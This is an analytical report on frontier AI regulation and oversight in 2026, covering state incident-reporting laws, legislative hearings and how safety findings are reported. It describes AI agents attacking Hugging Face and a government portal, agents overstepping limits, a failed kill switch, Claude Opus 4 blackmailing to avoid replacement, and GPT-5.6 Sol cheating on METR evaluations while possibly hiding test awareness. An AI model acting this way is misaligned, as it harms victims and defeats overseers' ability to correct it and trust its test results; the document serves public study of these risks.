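| EU AI Act | The AI Office | July 25, under the code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches | Nothing by a fixed date |

OpenAI announced its role on July 21, earlier than any of these deadlines. The Medicare breach is a better test of what a reporting duty could add. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on August 15 at the latest, almost four weeks before OpenAI emailed the Australian government. But the breach would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident in any of the three states. Even if it had, neither SB 53 nor the Illinois Act requires a developer to tell the victim. California officials may forward a report to certain bodies, including the governor and the federal government, but none of these is a foreign government.

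California's law also did not apply when Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents days after OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Mission Local reports that the state attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation into the OpenAI attack. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

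State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener was running for Congress when he made his claim about the attack, and nobody can test it now. The simpler remedy is to change the definition. Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking or biological ability, and security failures before they cause harm. They would also give officials power to investigate, since the present laws require little more than a date, a reason the incident qualifies and a short description.

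### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Illinois also requires an outside auditor, but its law specifies what the auditor must report, when the company must publish the findings, and the fine if it doesn't.

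The Accord might still have some indirect legal effect. If a company publicly claimed to follow it while ignoring it, California could argue that the claim was a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators have started work inside Anthropic and OpenAI since the Accord was signed, but both companies had promised to admit them before signing, so the Accord probably had little to do with the change.

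### Will Congress override the states?

Congress can pre-empt state laws, which means overriding them with a federal one, but it has not yet done so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

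The administration continued to oppose state AI regulation in 2026. In February it told a leader of Utah's Senate that a Republican bill requiring safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable", and the bill did not pass there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center's response that the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law. None of these actions is a statute, so the state duties remain in force.

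Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. In June, Obernolte and Trahan had circulated a draft that would have blocked state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group criticised that draft for doing too little about advanced AI.

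On November 19 Trahan proposed instead that the federal law set minimum requirements and leave more protective state laws in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Someone would have to decide which law is more protective, which could be difficult if each were stricter in a different respect. For example, the federal law might require a report on every sandbox escape within 15 days, while Illinois might require one within 72 hours but only for much more serious events.

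The technology industry wants one national standard. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues that inconsistent rules are especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, replied that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and that states need to be able to respond to new risks. The industry's argument is stronger for AI laws in general, of which states enacted 131 in 2025 by the industry's count, than for frontier safety laws. The three main state laws on frontier safety already share most of their definitions, and a company could meet all their incident deadlines by following the shortest.

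Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may still move faster than Congress. New York's Act and the first parts of Illinois's will take effect in January, before Congress has settled the question.

### Why would developers ask for regulation?

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but in August 2026, after its models had attacked Hugging Face, it publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Fortune (2026) reported. On September 9 it called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Amodei went further in his November essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", proposing a law that could block training or deployment. Such a law would create a real duty to prove safety claims, which none of the three state laws contains.

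Large companies may welcome expensive rules because smaller rivals can't afford them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the most basic audit would cost a start-up earning $5 million a year at least 6% of its revenue, compared with about 0.1% for a company earning $500 million.

But lawmakers can limit the duties to the largest firms, and so far they have. Illinois requires audits only of developers with revenue above $500 million. In California, a smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish basic information and report serious incidents, but SB 53's fines apply only to large developers. These limits protect small firms quite well, but a small company's model could be just as dangerous. SB 53 states that future models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks. A test based on computing power alone would catch more of these models, and it would still burden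 few small firms because few companies can afford to train a model on that scale.

Large developers also influence the details of these laws, which is a better reason for suspicion. A single national law could suit them mainly because it would replace stricter state ones. According to Rewind 93.5, Illinois lawmakers amended SB 315 in response to concerns from Anthropic, state senators and others, clarifying who may act as an auditor, what the audit includes and how to protect proprietary information. Some of these changes were probably sensible, but they also affect how much an auditor can find and how much the public can read.

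## What do legislative hearings and inquiries achieve?

Legislators can question developers without waiting for a new law. In 2026 politicians in Britain, Australia and the United States wrote to AI companies and called witnesses, and some committees published recommendations. The politicians seldom uncovered new facts. They had more success getting companies and officials to state positions in public that others could later compare with their actions.

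### What a committee can demand

A letter is a committee's mildest tool, and the recipient can ignore it. But if the committee sets deadlines and publishes its letters, it is obvious who failed to answer. On September 4 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Britain's AI minister about the Hugging Face attack. She asked for a reply by September 18 and said she intended to publish it. She also asked how Matt Clifford could remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, after accepting a global lobbying role at Anthropic.

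In a closed briefing, a company or an intelligence agency can tell legislators things that would be dangerous to publish, such as how a model helped its testers design a weapon. The legislators can't repeat what they learn, so voters have to trust their judgement. Witnesses at a public hearing usually reveal less, but anyone can check their answers.

Some legislatures can force people to cooperate. A US congressional committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, spent four months in prison in 2024 for defying one. Lying to a congressional investigation can be a crime even if the witness never took an oath. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, so a company on good terms with the administration has less to fear. Individual members of Congress can't issue subpoenas, and the majority party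 controls the committees that can.

Committees of the British House of Commons can also summon witnesses and demand papers. They can put witnesses under oath but rarely do. The House has almost no way to punish a refusal, and it last fined someone in 1666. In April 2019 it admonished the political strategist Dominic Cummings for refusing to appear before a committee, but by the end of July he was the prime minister's chief adviser. A summons has no force abroad, where most senior AI executives live.

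UK courts can't hold witnesses liable for what they tell a British parliamentary committee. This helps former employees who have signed confidentiality agreements, though an American employer might still sue them in an American court.

Most inquiries end with a report. A Commons committee can't make the government adopt its recommendations, but the government has two months to respond and must normally give reasons for rejecting any.

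### Four companies in an hour

On September 22 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote to invite Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to a hearing, although LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* reported that MPs had "summoned" them. The Committee asked the companies to say by September 29 whether they would attend, and to provide written answers before the hearing.

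The letters contained ten questions. According to Infobae, these covered compulsory safety testing, AISI's access to models and training data, and the personal responsibility of executives who approve a release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) adds another question, whether the companies would accept a duty to report serious incidents, including deception by a model and signs that human control was failing.

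All four companies appeared before the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on October 13, but none sent its chief executive. The witness list in the committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) shows that Anthropic and OpenAI sent their heads of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, Meta sent a vice president for policy, and Google DeepMind sent a senior director. Policy staff can explain a company's position on new laws, but they are poorly placed to explain how a test was run or why a warning was not acted on. The panels were scheduled an hour apart, which left about fifteen minutes for each company.

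The Committee heard first from four critics, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, both formerly of OpenAI. It then put their evidence to the companies while it was fresh, which is a good way to stop a hearing from becoming a series of prepared statements. *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (Koopman, 2026) reports the most alarming claim, in which a former OpenAI researcher told MPs that an Anthropic employee had considered a 5% chance of AI plotting against humanity. This claim deserves little weight because it is a second-hand account of one person's estimate, from a witness who had not worked at Anthropic.

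The critics were more useful on working conditions. According to SCL, a British society for technology law, they described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons to keep quiet. MPs can check such claims because a committee can ask to see the contracts.

The companies gave different answers on whether safety rules should be mandatory. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic thought they should be, and Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI thought some of them should be, starting with incident reporting. Owen Larter of Google DeepMind said his company's priority was standards, and Rob Sherman of Meta pointed out that Britain already had regulators for particular industries. Infobae interpreted Larter's and Sherman's answers as refusals to support binding rules.

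The answers from OpenAI and Anthropic revealed little that was new, since both companies had called for regulation in September. The other two answers were more revealing. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had publicly endorsed Amodei's call to slow frontier development, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). A company can favour a slowdown without wanting a law to enforce it, but anyone who had read only about the endorsement might have expected a more supportive answer from Larter.

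MPs also asked what the companies would do if British intelligence agencies or AISI warned them that a model was dangerous. Booth-Smith said that Anthropic would withdraw a model if it received convincing evidence, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. Duff Gordon said OpenAI would investigate at once and, if it controlled the model, could stop training or releasing it. Both men warned that other firms sometimes run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own infrastructure, where the developer may not be able to switch them off.

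These promises are worth having, but they let OpenAI decide whether the evidence is convincing, and "could" is a weaker commitment than "would". Stopping a model may also be harder than it sounds. Fladgate describes an incident on September 20 in which an automated kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand.

### What the officials admitted

The last panel consisted of officials. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, said the institute does not certify, approve or reject models. Even if the institute considers a model dangerous, it can't stop a company from releasing it. Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, agreed that the whole British regime is voluntary for now.

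The facts in these answers were already public, though reporters treated them as admissions. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* describes a 2024 Commons report in which MPs noted that the institute would not "designate any particular AI system as 'safe'" and worried that it had no power to insist on seeing models before release.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, had raised the same issue a month before the hearing. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* points out that AISI has no statutory power and that no British regulator can test an AI system before release or block it. But the government has a harder time implying that AISI has approved a model once AISI's own director has told Parliament that it doesn't approve any.

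In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, said senior officials had admitted that the government had still not decided how or when to act. The Committee made the hearing the start of a long-term inquiry and promised to track commitments and return to unanswered questions.

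### Ten gaps and a new regulator

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on November 18, 36 days after the hearing. The report lists ten gaps in Britain's protection against AI risks. The table, based on SCL's summary, pairs each gap with a remedy the Committee proposed.

| What Britain lacks | What the Committee wants |
|---|---|
| Definitions of unacceptable harm and risk | Ministers to set the limits, using AISI's evidence |
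| Legal power to examine models | Meaningful access for independent evaluators |
| Independent checks on safety claims | A regulator that can require them |
| Controls on training, internal use and containment | Power to pause high-risk training and testing |
| Safety evidence before release | A duty on developers of high-risk systems to substantiate their claims |
| Compulsory incident reporting | Reports of incidents and near misses |
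| Power to stop an unsafe model | Power to delay or ban a release, or suspend a service |
| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | International cooperation on high-risk releases |
| Clear liability and redress | Defined responsibility along the supply chain |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Protected channels for raising concerns |

The Committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The bill's regulator would be separate from AISI, so that the same people don't both measure a model's abilities and punish its developer. This seems wise, because companies may share less with an institute that can fine them. But a separate regulator would need access to AISI's findings, or it would have to repeat the work.

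Unlike California's SB 53, this would impose a duty to prove. The Committee also separates the factual questions from the moral ones. AISI would supply the evidence, and ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk society should accept. Companies and the public would have a right to know who set each limit and how to challenge it.

Ministers have their own reasons to be lenient. The Committee says AI could add up to £400 billion to economic output after ten years. That figure comes from the top of a range of productivity growth estimates, 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year. At the bottom, the gain would be less than a third as large.

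A British regulator would also have limited reach. The Committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies make most of the leading models. Britain could keep a model off its own market but could hardly stop a company from training it in California. It could do even less about open-weight models, which anyone can download, because suspending a service does not affect copies people already have.

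The Joint Committee on Human Rights had also asked for a bill and a regulator, but for different reasons. Its main concerns in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) are discrimination, privacy and the difficulty of getting redress. It gives the example of systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. It wants a single regulator for all AI and stricter duties for riskier systems. Not every witness thought the law was inadequate. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, said the challenges for privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

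The government's answer to the human rights committee was due in mid-November, and its answer to the business committee is due in mid-January 2027. Experience suggests neither committee should expect a bill soon. In 2024 the Commons science committee asked the government to explain what would trigger a decision to legislate, such as a certain level of computing power or model performance. It also wanted the next government to review the question every three months, as Computer Weekly reported. More than two years later, Britain still has no law on frontier AI safety.

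### The prime minister's evidence

On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the other Commons committees. He read out parts of a letter AISI had sent him over the weekend. AISI was "highly uncertain", but believed AI's capabilities could "advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham also revealed that a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had been "enabled using AI tools", according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

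He proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", with four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong, and can step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors

IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Britain hopes to secure this agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester on November 27–28, 2027. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

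The second and third aims closely match the gaps the business committee identified in incident reporting and independent checks. But Burnham presented them as goals for an agreement a year away, and the committee had warned less than two weeks earlier that international talks must not delay protection at home. The headline points of 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* did not include a domestic bill. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, so the arrangement is still voluntary for now, as Cat Little had described it.

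An international agreement will be difficult without the United States. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's warning with Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

The hearing did lead to some useful disclosure. Burnham asked AISI to publish its letter that afternoon, so outsiders could read the advice behind his warning. But revealing the letter was his choice, and MPs may not have known it existed. Burnham had also spoken privately to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days earlier, and pressed them on what their own research showed. The MPs on the business committee had questioned only policy staff from Amodei's and Hassabis's companies.

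### How other legislatures fared

| Inquiry | Main question | Answer | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US House letter, August | How often had OpenAI's internal models overstepped their limits, and whom did it tell? | Members of Congress had little success in getting key records | Democrats will control House committees from January 2027 |
| California hearing, August 10 | Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack? | A state official said it "did not meet the threshold" | The attorney general announced an investigation |
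| Australian hearing, October 6 | Why did OpenAI take so long to disclose the Medicare breach? | OpenAI admitted a mistake and promised faster notice | The committee urged the prime minister to require audits |
| UK hearing, October 13 | Should safety rules be compulsory? | OpenAI and Anthropic agreed, at least in part | The committee proposed a bill and a regulator |

The House letter asked the best question, because the answer would have been a number, but its 29 signatories could not compel a reply. A rough idea of the scale came instead from Axios, which Fladgate cites as reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had exceeded acceptable limits. From January, committees led by Democrats will be able to ask again by subpoena.

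Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened his own inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in September, as Axios reported. His party controlled the Senate, so he had a better chance than the House members of turning a request into an order.

The California hearing was the first to establish how the state interpreted its own law. The interpretation was unwelcome, but it gave legislators a specific problem to fix.

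The Australian hearing was probably the most productive, because it put Jason Kwon's admissions about the Medicare breach on record, along with his promise to notify victims earlier. The committee had a specific event to ask about, and people can use the emails and messages tabled in parliament to compare his account with the dates. The British MPs mostly asked what the rules should be, which witnesses can more easily answer without revealing anything.

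The Australian committee's Labor chair and Liberal deputy chair then wrote jointly to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. They recommended independent safety audits, deadlines for reporting incidents and early access to new models for the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. Companies that train frontier models in Australia would have to provide that access, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. The government had already said it aimed to introduce legislation by the end of the year, so the committee can claim more influence over what the legislation contains than over the decision to legislate.

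On October 5, the New York City Council heard sworn testimony from people at AI companies and recently departed employees. An oath is most useful when a witness states facts that someone can later prove false, and it adds little to a prediction about the future of AI. A city also has very little authority over how a company trains its models.

### What does a shelved model prove?

Duff Gordon's best argument at the British hearing was that OpenAI had scrapped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough" and "hadn't progressed enough with alignment". He called this "evidence that OpenAI takes safety really seriously", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*.

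An outsider can easily verify that OpenAI didn't release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, but the reason is harder to check. Reuters had reported in September that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A model with that fault does things nobody asked for, which is different from refusing too little and helping users with things it shouldn't. GPT-6.1 Astra may well have had both faults, but only the test results could show how serious each was.

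Even if Duff Gordon described the reason accurately, the decision is weaker evidence of good motives than he suggested. Suppose there are two kinds of company. One puts safety first and would shelve a model like this nine times out of ten. The other cares only about its reputation, but after a summer of scandals it would still shelve the model six times out of ten. Someone who initially thought OpenAI was equally likely to be either kind should now put the chance that it is the first kind at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. If the second kind would have shelved the model only two times out of ten, the figure would be 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. These numbers are made up to illustrate why caution is stronger evidence of good motives when a company is under less scrutiny.

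OpenAI's decision to give up a product launch in a very competitive market is more persuasive than a statement of values, but OpenAI picked this example itself. To judge whether the company is "racing to the bottom", MPs would need to know how many other models had similar test results and went on sale anyway.

A company may also keep using a model after shelving its release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, so keeping a model off the market would not have prevented that attack. Booth-Smith's assurance to MPs that Anthropic believed its "deployed models" were safe similarly leaves out any model the company hasn't released.

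By December, AISI had tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The Committee could follow up Duff Gordon's answer with a few short questions:

- What result did GPT-6.1 Astra need to pass, and did OpenAI set that standard before running the tests?
- Who decided to shelve it, and on what date?
- Did staff continue to use it?
- Did GPT-6.2 Astra pass the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed?

OpenAI could answer all of these questions without revealing anything dangerous, and AISI or the evaluators now working inside the company could confirm the answers if OpenAI gave them the records.

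### Are hearings just theatre?

Someone cynical about hearings could find plenty of support in the British one. Byrne told Wired that he wanted to expose the companies' differences and show that voluntary self-regulation couldn't be trusted, so he seems to have reached his main conclusion before anyone spoke. The officials' most quoted answers repeated facts that Parliament already had. The companies sent people whose job is talking to politicians. Some of the public may have thought afterwards that somebody had dealt with the problem.

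Whether the answers were useful matters more than Byrne's motives. A prosecutor also starts with a view of the case, and the evidence can still be good. The Committee used what it heard to write detailed proposals within five weeks. The proposals are harder to dismiss as an attack on the government because the Committee's members come from the governing party as well as two opposition parties.

It is much less clear that hearings and inquiries changed what governments did. Burnham's warning came 12 days after the report, but also just after AISI's letter and a serious cyberattack, either of which could explain it. The Australian government was already planning a law. In California, the attorney general might have investigated OpenAI without any hearing.

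The record is valuable mainly if people use it. A statement like "we take safety seriously" is not worth looking up, because no event could clearly contradict it. Kwon's promise to notify victims early is much better, since the next breach will show whether OpenAI keeps it. Booth-Smith's promise to withdraw a dangerous model falls between the two, because no British law would require AISI or Anthropic to tell the public if AISI gave a private warning and Anthropic found the evidence unconvincing.

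## Why are technical risk findings hard to debate in public?

Legislators and voters rarely see a technical finding in its original form. By the time it reaches them, company staff, journalists and politicians have usually each shortened it, and the first thing they tend to cut is the conditions under which the result holds. In 2025, one of the best-known findings about AI reached a congressional hearing about five weeks after it appeared in a system card.

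### The blackmail test

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4, then its newest model, would threaten an engineer to avoid being replaced. Anthropic had asked Claude to act as an assistant at a fictional company and let it read the company's emails. These implied that the company would soon replace Claude with a new AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work, Anthropic told Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

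When Claude had other options, it strongly preferred gentler methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Anthropic therefore designed the scenario so that Claude could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. Claude chose blackmail in the famous 84% of runs even though the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing Claude's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system's values were different.

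Anthropic also wrote that extreme actions like this were "rare and difficult to elicit", which seems to contradict the 84%. But the 84% applies only inside the scenario. To estimate the danger in ordinary use, someone would also need to know how often a similar situation arises:

Chance of blackmail in a conversation = chance that such a situation arises × 84%

If the situation in the blackmail test arose in one in ten million real conversations, and Claude had 100 million conversations a day, it would face that situation ten times a day. It would attempt blackmail in about eight of those cases if it behaved as it did in the test. These numbers are invented, but they show that a very rare behaviour can still be worth worrying about.

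The press mostly explained that the scenario was invented, but not in the headlines. Nolan's (2025) headline, *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, reads like a report of a real event, although the summary below it mentions a "fictional test". The Decoder ran a headline in which Claude blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced, with no sign that the engineer was fictional. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) mentions the fictional emails in the text. "Ability" is slightly the wrong word, because any model that can write an email is able to blackmail someone, and the test was about whether Claude would do so.

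PC Gamer put the 84% figure in its headline without describing the scenario, though it warned in the article that the figure "requires context". It also said in the headline that Claude deceived strategically more than any other frontier model, but Apollo Research had reported this about an early version, which was far too willing to obey harmful instructions. Anthropic believed that the released version behaved much like other models on sale, but had no results from the same tests to prove it.

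The programmer Simon Willison, who had no special access, did better by quoting Anthropic's wording at length on his blog, including the instruction about goals and the condition that ethical means were unavailable.

### Representative Dunn's question

On June 25, 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark described the test to the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. His account, transcribed in the committee's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), was mostly fair. He explained that the company was fictional, that the situation was extreme and that nobody had yet seen the behaviour in the real world. He added that models from every major lab did similar things when tested. But he did not mention the instruction about goals or the lack of any other option.

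More of the conditions were left out during questioning. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, asked about a related experiment in which an AI called Alex could let a man called Kyle die to avoid being replaced. Clark replied that in extreme circumstances models "sometimes" take such actions. Krishnamoorthi said, "So the answer is yes," and Clark agreed, turning a result about how often models act this way into a general statement about what AI does.

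Neal Dunn, a Republican from Florida, was more careful, stressing that the blackmail was an experiment. But he also described Claude as resisting "despite clear instructions to the contrary", and Anthropic's description of the scenario contains no such instructions. If anything, the prompt pushed Claude towards resisting. Dunn asked whether he should be worried that his own computer could turn on him and use his banking data, "and if not, why not?"

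Clark told Dunn not to worry, because AI companies do this research and publish it, increasingly in partnership with the government. He then suggested looking for the same behaviour in Chinese models. Dunn said he was "not sure" he felt "a lot better". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, agreed with Clark that companies should publish more of this research, but pointed out that this doesn't explain why Dunn shouldn't worry.

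Mowshowitz is right, because Dunn asked whether the behaviour was dangerous and Clark replied that Dunn would hear about it if it was. A better answer would have been that it took a contrived situation to produce the blackmail, and that the risk would grow as people gave AI systems access to their email and bank accounts. Clark's assurance about openness now looks optimistic too, because when an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal a year later, the public didn't hear about it for 97 days.

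### Three scores for one model

Numbers can be as hard to convey as stories. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this isn't how long the model can run.

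Sol cheated on some tasks. In one, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count such attempts, and its result depended almost entirely on that decision.

| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | A headline it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | OpenAI's new model falls behind its rivals |
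| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | AI can do nearly two weeks' work |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given | AI can do almost seven weeks' work |

The results differ so much because they depend on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It succeeds without cheating in four, cheats in three and fails in three. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40% and the time horizon is below 20 hours. If the tester discards the three attempts that involved cheating, the rate is four out of seven, or 57%, and the horizon is above 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer still.

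Each rule is defensible for some purpose. An employer who wants finished work would treat cheating as failure. Someone worried about what the model could do if it tried might think that a model clever enough to break the test could also have done the task, though that doesn't follow. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. The interval for the middle figure runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

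Most of the coverage included this point. R&D World reported all three figures and the very wide interval. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compared the result to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* focused on the cheating, and its headline claimed that Sol cheated more than any previous model, but METR had compared only the cheating it detected in the public models it had tested with the same tools.

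METR's actual judgement of the risk, which was easier to miss, was that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that no GPT-5.6 model reaches even the lower "High" threshold. A model could reach High without reaching Critical, so METR's judgement does not confirm OpenAI's claim, though a reader could easily take it as support.

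### A trial that supports both sides

The most careful experiment on whether AI helps amateurs with dangerous biology is just as easy to quote selectively. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks, the volunteers attempted five tasks that model how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no human guidance and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

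The main outcome was whether a volunteer completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). A journalist could fairly report that AI gave no measurable help. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the result would have been 7.8% against 6.6%, and the headline might have been the opposite.

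The trial was too small to settle the question. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the success rate from 5% to 10%. Hong and colleagues' 95% interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The researchers also combined results from all five tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned in advance. It estimated that AI would multiply the success rate at a "typical" task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 in 100 novices would succeed without AI, about 14 would succeed with it, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 26. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was 85.5%.

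A headline could therefore also read "AI makes novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed", but it would mislead anyone who took success to mean making a virus. The estimate for the three core tasks together was lower, at 1.32, and its interval also included the possibility of no benefit. Quantum Zeitgeist's headline, *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices*, is accurate, but 55% of the volunteers without AI also succeeded at that task.

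*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, reports both that AI gave no statistically significant advantage on the hardest measure and that there was a "positive trend" at individual steps. A fair account probably can't be much shorter, but it still needs a date, because the volunteers used models that are now more than a year old.

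### The same mistakes again

Several of these problems come from elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to do something. If testers want to know whether a model can help make a weapon, more effort gives a more reliable answer. About 40% of the volunteers with AI in the biology trial never uploaded an image to ask what had gone wrong, so more skilled users might have got more help. But if testers want to know how a model tends to behave, more effort makes the answer less typical of ordinary use. Anthropic had to remove all the model's other options to get its blackmail result. A politician who hears that experts "managed to make the AI do it" therefore can't tell whether to be more or less worried.

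People also read the absence of evidence of risk as evidence of safety. The biology trial didn't find a significant effect, but that doesn't show there was none. A researcher on the trial, writing for METR (2026), noted that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. That was reasonable, but the trial covered only novices and didn't test whether AI could help a team of experts design something new.

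Even good behaviour is hard to interpret when a model can recognise tests. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported Sol's fairly blatant misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to hide their misbehaviour. Transformer reported that Sol mentioned being tested far less often than its predecessor, which could mean that Sol recognised fewer tests or that it more often concealed recognising them.

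To an outsider, METR's position can sound impossible to refute, because even good behaviour can be taken as proof of cunning. But METR said that deep access to the developer's internal systems would help to settle the question. Events have also tested the reassurance that misbehaviour gets noticed. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after OpenAI had failed to act on several warnings, so noticing misbehaviour was clearly not enough.

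Sometimes the details are too dangerous to publish. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. Anthropic doesn't publish the results, and to protect nuclear secrets, the government shares only high-level measures and guidance even with Anthropic. This secrecy is justified, but when an official says the tests raised no concerns, the public can't judge how good the tests were.

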